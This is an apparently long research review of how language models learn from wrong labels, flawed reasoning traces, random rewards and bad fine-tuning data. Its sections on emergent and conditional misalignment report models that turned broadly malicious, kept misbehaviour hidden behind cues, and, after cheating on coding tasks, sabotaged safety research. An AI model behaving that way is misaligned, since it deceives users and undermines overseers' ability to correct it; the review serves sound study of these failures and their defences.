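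Other incomplete training data can also bring out a general ability. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt (2024) trained models on responses without the matching instructions, and the models still learned to follow instructions. Models trained only on narrow tasks, such as writing poetry, also wrote recipes when asked.

### Flipped labels and identical labels

Later experiments found that some models do follow flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt flipped labels, while smaller ones could not. If so, small models ignore wrong labels partly because they are less capable, and a more capable model may be easier to mislead with consistent errors.

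Whether a model learns flipped labels depends on the task as well as the model's size. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model learned them on tasks that required understanding a passage, including some models with little more than a billion parameters. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the experiment tests a model's ability to adapt or its tendency to stick to the right answer.

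Labels can also mislead a model without being random or flipped. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, labeled all eight examples "cat" and then asked six models about descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

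Nonsense labels had a similar effect. With five made-up words as labels, the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian explanation, since a learner should learn nothing about the task from varied nonsense. But a learner could reasonably infer from the labels which answers are allowed, and that "dog" isn't one of them.

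Measurements inside a small Llama model support the idea that examples select among existing abilities. When every example was labeled "cat", the model's middle layers still encoded the right answer almost 100% of the time, but later layers overrode it to match the examples. All of Liu's models are small by 2026 standards, so the results don't show how far such labels would override what the leading models have learned.

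### Training only on incorrect solutions

A *reasoning trace*, the written steps that lead to an answer, shows how to work through a problem, while a single label gives little more than the answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the steps are useful when the answer is wrong. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 math problems. A program sorted the solutions into 22,222 with correct final answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones, and the researchers fine-tuned other models on one set or the other. The table shows these models' average percentage scores on five math tests after ordinary SFT.

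| Model | Before training | Trained on correct traces | Trained on incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these models and two versions of the training loss, training on incorrect traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy that training on correct ones did, and 94.7% of the improvement. Llama kept the smallest share of its improvement in the table, about 79%. The pattern also held with a different teacher and with science questions as training material.

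The models improved even on the problems whose wrong solutions they were trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of these problems before training, 34.6% after training on incorrect traces, and 36.4% after training on correct ones. Averaging over the final answers can't explain the gain from incorrect traces, because none of those traces ended in the right answer.

Yu and colleagues then looked for gains that new knowledge was unlikely to explain. For each of two larger models, they picked problems the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 problems for one and 643 for the other. Training on many solutions to these easy problems helped about as much as training on 3,000 random ones. The researchers conclude that the solutions mainly teach a model to organize what it knows into sustained, step-by-step work.

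Their detailed results also support this view. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.1% of the test problems per attempt, but 62.8% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on either kind of trace raised the per-attempt rate to about 43%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose only to about 70%. Some of the successes before training may have been lucky guesses, but much of the improvement seems to come from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve occasionally.

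Incorrect traces are also useful as a supplement to correct ones. A model trained on 512 correct traces scored 20.4%, and adding five times as many incorrect traces raised the score to 26.4%. Because the larger set also contained more text, this result shows that adding incorrect traces is better than adding none, but it doesn't show that they are as good as correct ones.

### Whether a wrong answer means bad reasoning

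One problem in Yu and colleagues' data asks for the product $\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 2008/4 = 502. One incorrect trace identifies the pattern and explains the cancellation, but starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2, so almost all of its reasoning is still worth copying. The researchers acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces are near misses like this one. Their results therefore show tolerance of local slips but provide little evidence about nonsensical traces.

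Right answers can also come from bad reasoning. In an example from *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a model had to count the ways a student could choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It counted the cases wrongly, added 3 + 3 + 3, and got 9, the correct answer. The researchers checked ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from each of two models by hand. Four of the first model's right-answer traces and two of the second's had fundamental flaws. Six of the first model's wrong-answer traces and seven of the second's had only minor problems. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the final answer is a poor guide to the quality of the steps.

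The same researchers compared model-written traces with correct solutions written by people. The table gives the percent accuracy of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. In Countdown, the model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target number.

| Training data | Competition math | School math | Programming | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 17 | 29 | 22 | – |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 19 | 40 | 26 | 16 |
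| Model-written, right answer | 23 | 38 | 29 | 36 |

Traces with wrong answers beat correct human solutions on all three tasks that allow the comparison. Wording seems to be part of the reason. When a larger model paraphrased the human solutions to the competition problems, accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for one model and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter model. A model may learn a way of working more easily when the examples resemble its own writing.

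Correctness still mattered when the wording was similar. On Countdown, traces with right answers worked more than twice as well as traces with wrong answers. The model started near zero on this task and had less ability to draw on. A Countdown solution is also useless unless every operation is exact.

Chandra and colleagues also asked a model to write thoroughly flawed solutions to the competition problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with right-answer traces. Accuracy was 23% with no flawed traces, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% with half, 12% with three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Before any training, the model had scored 12% without examples in its prompt. The flawed traces had the usual layout and familiar wording, so a good format alone doesn't make an example useful.

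Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, report a case where removing wrong answers seemed to hurt. Their method trains reasoning models to write shorter solutions. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on one competition and 53.3% on another, while training on only the 421 traces with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. But the filtered set was much smaller and had lost most of the long attempts at hard problems. Each competition also has only 30 problems, so the first difference amounts to two problems. The result is a reason to be wary of filtering by final answer alone, but it doesn't show that the wrong answers themselves helped.

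### Errors that pull new answers toward them

If models take their way of working from examples, they should also pick up mistakes in that way of working. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with one or two incorrect solutions, told them to check these, and asked for a new solution. They tested 11 models on eight tasks, using problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20 points lower than when the models solved the problems from scratch.

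The effect varied widely. On problems from one 2024 competition, a single wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, but GPT-5's only from 88.8% to 88.1%. GPT-5 lost more on the following year's competition, falling from 87.5% to 81.7%.

To see what the models were copying, the researchers used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and measured the difference between two solutions by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. After seeing a wrong solution, the models wrote new ones structurally closer to it than the solutions they wrote from scratch, so they were reusing parts of the failed approach, not just its final answer.

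Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect, much as error messages did little to stop the repeated tool calls described earlier. When two Nemotron models correctly rejected the draft themselves, their accuracy returned to about its normal level or above. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than usual after rejecting it, so a model can evidently judge an example correctly and still be influenced by it.

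These results fit the fourth view better than they first appear to. A random label gives the model one word to copy, while a failed solution gives it a complete approach. An error does little harm if it is outside the part of the example the model picks up, but in a failed solution the error is part of the approach.

### Damage that reinforcement learning can repair

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) found much more harm from wrong traces than Yu and colleagues did. Misra and colleagues used a program to insert errors, such as multiplying instead of dividing, into correct solutions to school math problems. The mistake usually carried through to the final answer. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the data and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy was 43.6% after training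 on correct solutions, and averaged 13.8% when every training example contained an error.

The damage depended on where the errors were. Errors in the first equation did more damage than errors in the last. Examples with correct steps and a wrong final answer did the most damage, and those with wrong steps and the right answer did the least. The test graded only final answers, so a model that had learned to write a wrong number after sound reasoning got no credit for the reasoning. The errors were also deliberate and present in every example, unlike a competent model's occasional slips.

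The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with correct rewards. Accuracy rose to about 60% on average, whether the earlier training data had been entirely correct or entirely corrupted. Across all the versions, accuracy before reinforcement learning barely correlated with accuracy afterwards. The bad traces had changed what the model tended to write without preventing it from learning to solve the problems.

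An even more minimal starting point worked better. The researchers trained the model on eight three-line traces containing false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then applied reinforcement learning. Accuracy reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after starting from full correct solutions and 35.0% without SFT. False sums can't have taught the model arithmetic, so the traces must have helped by showing it the layout of a question, some reasoning and an answer. The researchers suspect that the longer training on full solutions left the model less free to explore.

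The low figure for reinforcement learning alone may be partly due to formatting, because the test accepted answers only in a fixed layout. With 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1%, and the other starting points raised this by less than ten percentage points. This again suggests that the examples made an existing ability easier to use. But the evidence comes from one small model and one set of school problems, and the repair relied on a reward based on whether answers were correct.

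### When a model's own labels are better

The last piece of evidence compares labels that are equally accurate but contain different mistakes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label data without any human answers. Their method looks for a set of labels $D$ that maximizes

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D),$$

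where $D_{-i}$ is all the other labeled examples, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which happens when the labels all express one concept that the model understands. The second rules out contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct.

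Models fine-tuned on these labels did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones at judging math solutions (77.0% against 78.1%) and recognizing common misconceptions (90.9% against 92.0%). At choosing the more helpful and harmless response, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels.

The content of the labels mattered even when the error rate was the same. The researchers took a set of correct labels, changed some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels, and put each set in prompts. The model's own labels did substantially better on all the tasks, so the models were not simply tolerating some wrong labels, whatever the mistakes were.

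This is the opposite of what the statistical account would suggest, which is that random errors do less harm than systematic ones, as they did in the weak-to-strong experiments. A prompt holds far fewer examples (160 in one of these tasks) than a training set, so random errors have less chance to cancel. The model's own mistakes are also consistent with its understanding of the task, so they may help it recognize the concept the examples have in common, while random mistakes make that concept less clear.

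The method fails when the model has no suitable concept. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The labels the model generated led to results no better than guessing. Pretraining could not have taught the model that these particular readers liked the sun, so it could learn their preference only from labels that reflected it.

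## Fifth view: the learner infers who gave the example and why

Besides bringing out one of a model's abilities, as in the fourth view, an example may bring out a character. A pretrained language model has learned to predict text by doctors, cranks, con artists and comedians, who would answer the same question differently. In the fifth view, a bad example is evidence about who wrote it and why, and training on it makes the model respond more like that kind of author. The same text can teach different things depending on why it seems to have been written.

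### Three possible authors

Suppose someone asks for a short program and gets one that works but has an undisclosed security hole. Let $a$ be the kind of author, $x$ the request and $y$ the answer. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, a)\,P(a)}{\sum_{a'} P(y \mid x, a')\,P(a')}.$$

$P(a)$ is the learner's prior probability that the author is of kind $a$, and $P(y \mid x, a)$ is the probability that such an author gives answer $y$ to request $x$. The table uses invented numbers for a careless author, a malicious author, and an obliging author, who is competent and does what users ask.

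| Author | Prior | Chance of insecure code after an ordinary request | Chance after a request for flawed code for a security class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 80% |
| Obliging | 89% | 1% | 90% |

After one unexplained example, the malicious author's share is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 out of a total of 0.0369 for all three authors, or 22%. Repeating the calculation for further examples by the same author gives these probabilities:

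| Author | One unexplained example | Three unexplained examples | Three requested examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 54% | 14% | 5% |
| Malicious | 22% | 86% | 0.7% |
| Obliging | 24% | under 0.1% | 94% |

One security hole is most likely a mistake. Three insecure programs in a row are better explained by malice, because a careless author would probably have got at least one right. If someone asked for the insecure code, it is hardly any evidence of malice, however often it appears.

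The inference also affects what the learner predicts on unrelated questions. If malicious authors gave harmful advice 30% of the time and the others never did, a learner expecting the same author to answer would assign harmful advice a probability of 26% after the three unexplained examples and 0.2% after the three requested ones.

Ordinary training can produce a similar update without any explicit reasoning about authors. Imagine a model that mixes the three authors' answers, with a logit $z_a$ setting the weight $P(a)$ of each. The gradient of the SFT objective is then

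$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a} \log P(y \mid x) = P(a \mid x, y) - P(a).$$

One unexplained example pushes the malicious author's logit up with a strength of 0.22 − 0.01 = 0.21, while a requested example leaves it almost unchanged. But a real network doesn't contain a list of authors, and training can also change what each author would write. For example, it could teach the model that an obliging author writes insecure code, without changing the rest of the model's behavior. We need experiments to determine which change happens.

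Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply this reasoning to chatbots. They treat the assistant as a character that the model simulates, and ask what kind of character would give each training response. In their analogy, a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior this idea explains. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) shows that small networks can learn genuine Bayesian inference about hidden causes, but its results don't transfer directly to large models.

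### Insecure code with and without a request

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a vulnerability. The users hadn't asked for vulnerable code, and the answers contained no warning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the work, Owain Evans describes the user as a kind of novice making very simple requests.

The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to much broader bad behavior.

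The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first figure rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

One control dataset paired the same requests with secure code. A second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. The apparent motive for writing the code can explain the difference, but the code alone can't, because the second control contained the same code as the main experiment.

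### Obvious and subtle errors

Other kinds of wrong answer have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

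A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned, so the effect isn't simply the loss of that training. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward is only a number and carries much less information than a written answer. The researchers suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it.

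Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. On the fifth view, this may be because advice never to see a doctor could be a joke, while a detailed and plausible wrong answer is better evidence of an intent to mislead. Consistent with this, models trained on obvious errors gave more satirical or absurd answers. But the grader counted such answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, which may account for some of the difference in misalignment.

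The mathematics result seems to conflict with the experiment by Yu and colleagues in the previous section, where training on wrong solutions improved accuracy. But the two studies measured different things, and their wrong answers had different origins. Yu and colleagues used a model's failed attempts to answer correctly, while the bad answers in the mathematics result came from GPT-4o, which was told to write wrong answers. Unintended and deliberate errors are evidence of different kinds of author, although neither study varied only the intent behind the errors.

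Some datasets cause emergent misalignment without containing anything harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It became misaligned to some extent, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. The researchers suggest that the model still infers malice from these answers. That would be a poor inference, since people with odd tastes in music are rarely malicious.

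### Features that represent characters

If a model draws on characters it already knows, its internal activity should contain traces of them. Wang and colleagues looked for these traces with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on wrong answers, selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and tested each by artificially strengthening it.

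The feature with the most control over misalignment, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. One for sarcasm in fiction was more active after training on obvious errors than after training on subtle ones, which fits the idea that the model takes obvious errors as a sign that the writer is joking.

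The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's answers showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, some models' written reasoning mentioned characters such as a "bad boy" persona.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

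Nadaf found persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. To find them, Nadaf had the model read identical responses after a description of the speaker as reckless or cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Removing these directions from the activity throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the model without training it on bad advice raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

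This is strong evidence that broad misalignment depends on something already in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment doesn't separate learning a general character from learning the specific bad advice.

### Asking for bad behavior during training

If a bad example does damage because of what it implies about its author, a suitable explanation for the example should prevent the damage. *Inoculation prompting* adds such an explanation to the training data. The trainers keep the bad response but change the prompt to ask for the bad behavior, then leave out the request when they use the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

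Tan and colleagues first tried it on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from ordinary training. When every training prompt began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, it still answered in Spanish but used almost no capitals.

They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tests, and the unpopular tastes. This inoculation greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the instruction.

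The meaning of the prompt matters. An instruction describing an assistant whose code often has subtle errors prevented misalignment, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed. In another test, the researchers taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them, so a prompt's wording alone can't explain the result.

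In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four datasets that combined a useful skill with an unwanted habit. They also measured the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the habit before training and how well it worked as an inoculation.

| Useful skill | Unwanted habit | Inoculation prompt asks for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Passing only the visible test | Code that fails on other inputs | 0.57 |
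| Scoring restaurant reviews | Favoring reviews that mention ambiance | Higher scores for those reviews | 0.90 |
| Finding common divisors | Agreeing with users' wrong solutions | Treating the user as correct | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive replies | Harassment | A mean or harassing reply | 0.69 |

The coding result shows how a model can learn intended behavior from examples that don't demonstrate it. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter base model entirely on solutions that passed only the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. The researchers suggest that it learned to follow instructions and write valid Python from the cheating solutions without learning to cheat.

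The correlations fit the explanation that when a prompt already makes the bad response likely, training has little left to change, so the model's general behavior changes less. But inoculation also worked on the 7-billion-parameter base model, which no prompt made cheat before training. The coding correlation in the table comes from a different model, Mixtral. Wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

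Inoculation is no longer limited to small experiments. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes how training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced misalignment from such cheating by 75% to 90% and that the company had begun using inoculation to train Claude.

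The method requires trainers to know in advance which behavior they want to avoid. In their summary for Anthropic, Wichers and colleagues add that the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that it sometimes became less effective with longer training.

### Misbehavior that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that several apparent fixes for misalignment leave a model misaligned in situations that resemble its training, which they call *conditional misalignment*. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers with and without a cue from the training data.

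| Model and training | No cue | With a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20 | 65 | Coding context |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | below 0.4 | 22.3 | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | near 0 | 0.41 | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0 | 7.1 | Prompt about preparing a class |

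The second row gives what an ideal learner might infer from mixed data. If one author writes bad code and another gives good advice, the format of a request shows which author to expect. GPT-4o behaved similarly after training on recipes in which all the fish dishes were poisonous and the others were safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, it gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

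The last row is harder to explain, because an author who was asked for insecure code has a good reason to write it. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment under either kind of prompt, so the misalignment came from the insecure examples. In GPT-4o, the same training produced only 0.3% misalignment with the cue. A request for bad code evidently weakens the inference a model draws about the code's author, but doesn't always eliminate it.

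Inoculation prompts can become cues themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Asked its name in the format of the Hitler answers, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. They also trained models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction in the prompt, most of these models almost never said "Hitler", but putting it back raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the persona in some models, so the models were responding to the prompt's words as well as its meaning.

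Some of the benefit of inoculation may come from using different prompts in training and testing. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that a phrase repeated throughout the training data can make a behavior depend on that phrase. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt often weakened its effect on the unwanted trait. The change in prompts can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated prompts were also removed at test time and worked much less well in both original studies.

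Training a model on its own responses reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. With that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had.

Including written reasoning, which might explain that the user wants a wrong answer, also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. It still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the empty markers around it, so the explanations account for little of the improvement.

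### Narrowing the side effects

Two projects from 2026 try to keep the benefits of inoculation while creating fewer hidden triggers. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with a small set of additional weights. They first train these weights to produce the unwanted trait, then freeze them while a second set learns the task from mixed data. Because the first set already produces the trait, training puts less pressure on the second set to learn it. They then discard the first set.

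This works even when a prompt can't bring out the trait. The researchers trained a model on French text written in a cipher it couldn't yet use. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas it learned both with inoculation prompting. The basic adapter also left fewer and weaker triggers across the tests. But versions that preserved more of the wanted trait usually suppressed less of the unwanted one, and the results across nine tasks were too uncertain to establish how much better the adapters were.

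Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, use a few clean examples instead. Ordinary inoculation never shows the model behaving well when nobody has asked it to misbehave. They take the 5% of examples without the unwanted trait, repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training data, and pair them with varied prompts that don't ask for the trait. The other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

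Across six tasks, this reduced the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts and preserved more of the wanted one than ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less, so the new prompts contributed to the gain. Mistaking bad examples for clean ones did considerable harm, while mistaking clean examples for bad ones did little. The models still showed the unwanted trait when asked for it, and they showed more of it than models trained only on clean data across all the prompts that didn't ask for it.

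### Whether the model infers anything about an author

Much of this has a simpler explanation. A model can fit bad medical advice by learning to give harmful answers in general or only about medicine. If it already has a general feature for harmfulness, strengthening that feature may be the easier change. The model would then become broadly misaligned without representing who wrote the examples or why.

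Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training schedules that would reduce broad misalignment while fitting the narrow data equally well, but found no strong example. They could also use the original model's internal activity to predict which questions would lead to misaligned answers. Both findings are consistent with a general feature that existed before training, but that feature could represent a type of character or just a type of answer.

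The requested-code control should help decide between these explanations, but Nadaf's results on it are mixed. The first training step on unexplained insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers more than the first step on requested code did. The difference was only about 7% of the push the two shared, and a step on harmless chat pushed harder than either. After full training, the requested-code models gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on unexplained code. In this smaller model, the original pattern was absent or, if anything, reversed.

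The speed of recovery also fits poorly with a strict Bayesian account. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment caused by 6,000 insecure examples to 0.1% with about 120 secure ones. A learner that weighted every example equally would need far more evidence to revise its inference about the author. However, in the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), much of the apparently rapid recovery came from a difference in response length between the datasets.

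Other accounts question whether the model adopts a coherent character at all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training partly erodes a model's ability to distinguish characters. After such training, models answering questionnaires in character chose more extreme ratings and gave less consistent answers when asked again. Measurement is also a problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

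The gradient formula shows that strengthening whatever feature best predicts an example can have the same result as inferring its author, if the feature represents a kind of author. The experiments with Alice and Bob suggest that what a model knows about characters affects what it learns. The adapters suppress unwanted traits without any stated request or motive, so reducing what training needs to change can be enough to suppress them. Triggers with the opposite meaning suggest that models also learn associations with particular words, which an inference about motive wouldn't produce.

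## Do random rewards teach a model anything?

A bad example can still show a model what a task looks like or what follows from an action, but a reward decided by coin toss contains no such information. If a model gets better at mathematics when its answers are rewarded at random, the improvement must come from the model, the questions or the training method. Random rewards are therefore a good test of whether training adds new abilities or draws on old ones.

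In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics. They trained it with GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question, and replaced correct rewards with worse ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| Which answers earn a reward | Change in accuracy (points) |
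|---|---|
| Correct ones | +29.1 |
| Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Those matching a wrong answer the model often gave | +24.1 |
| Any answer, with a 50% chance | +21.4 |
| Any with a final answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

The low starting score is a reason for caution. The same team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

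### How a coin toss changes a model

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and coin flips give them rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training makes the first and third answers more likely and the other two less likely, whether or not they are right.

For any given set of answers, the opposite coin tosses are equally likely and would produce the opposite update, so the updates average to zero. As Shao and colleagues point out, a model that is usually right gets most of its penalties, as well as most of its rewards, for right answers. An improvement therefore can't be explained simply by most of the rewards going to right answers.

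But a model is trained on only one series of tosses. Each toss changes it slightly, and the changes can add up, as in a random walk. The tosses act only on behavior that appears in the model's answers, so its existing tendencies determine how it can change.

In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in words alone. If both accuracies stayed the same, the model would score 59% if luck raised the share of answers with code to 95%, and 40% if luck lowered it to 35%.

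In the experiment, random rewards raised the share of answers using code to 95.6%. By the same arithmetic, the switch to code explains about 10 of the 21 points. Further tests also suggest that code matters. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen's accuracy by 15.0 points without training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. The reward for boxed answers also stopped helping Qwen when the researchers withheld it from answers containing code. The reward for wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so other habits must matter too.

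When the researchers varied the chance of a reward from 0.1% to 70%, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points every time. We would expect some runs to lose accuracy if the walk had no preferred direction, so something may have biased it toward higher accuracy.

One possible source of tilt is that equal and opposite updates can have unequal effects on behavior. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give an approximation for the average change in a smooth measure of behavior $f$ after an update with step size $\eta$:

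$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta f] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f \; C\big).$$

Here $\nabla^2 f$ describes how $f$ curves as the parameters change, and $C$ describes the spread of the random updates. The result can be positive or negative. For example, if a habit has a probability of 10% and its logit moves up or down by 1 with equal chance, the new probability is 23% or 4%, which averages to nearly 14%. If the habit starts at 65%, the average falls to 62%. In this simple case the effect makes common habits less likely on average, so it doesn't explain why Qwen wrote more code.

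### Clipping and common habits

Shao and colleagues propose that the tilt comes from *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far the model moves when it makes several updates from one batch of answers. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. For an answer with advantage $A$, training maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

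where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a rewarded token gets no further push once its probability has risen by a fifth. A token that starts at 0.60 can rise to 0.72 before the push stops, while one that starts at 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. On this account, chance rewards strengthen what the model already tends to write more than they strengthen anything unusual.

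In one experiment, random rewards added about 21 points with clipping and produced no reliable gain without it. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as the main explanation for such gains and says they do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

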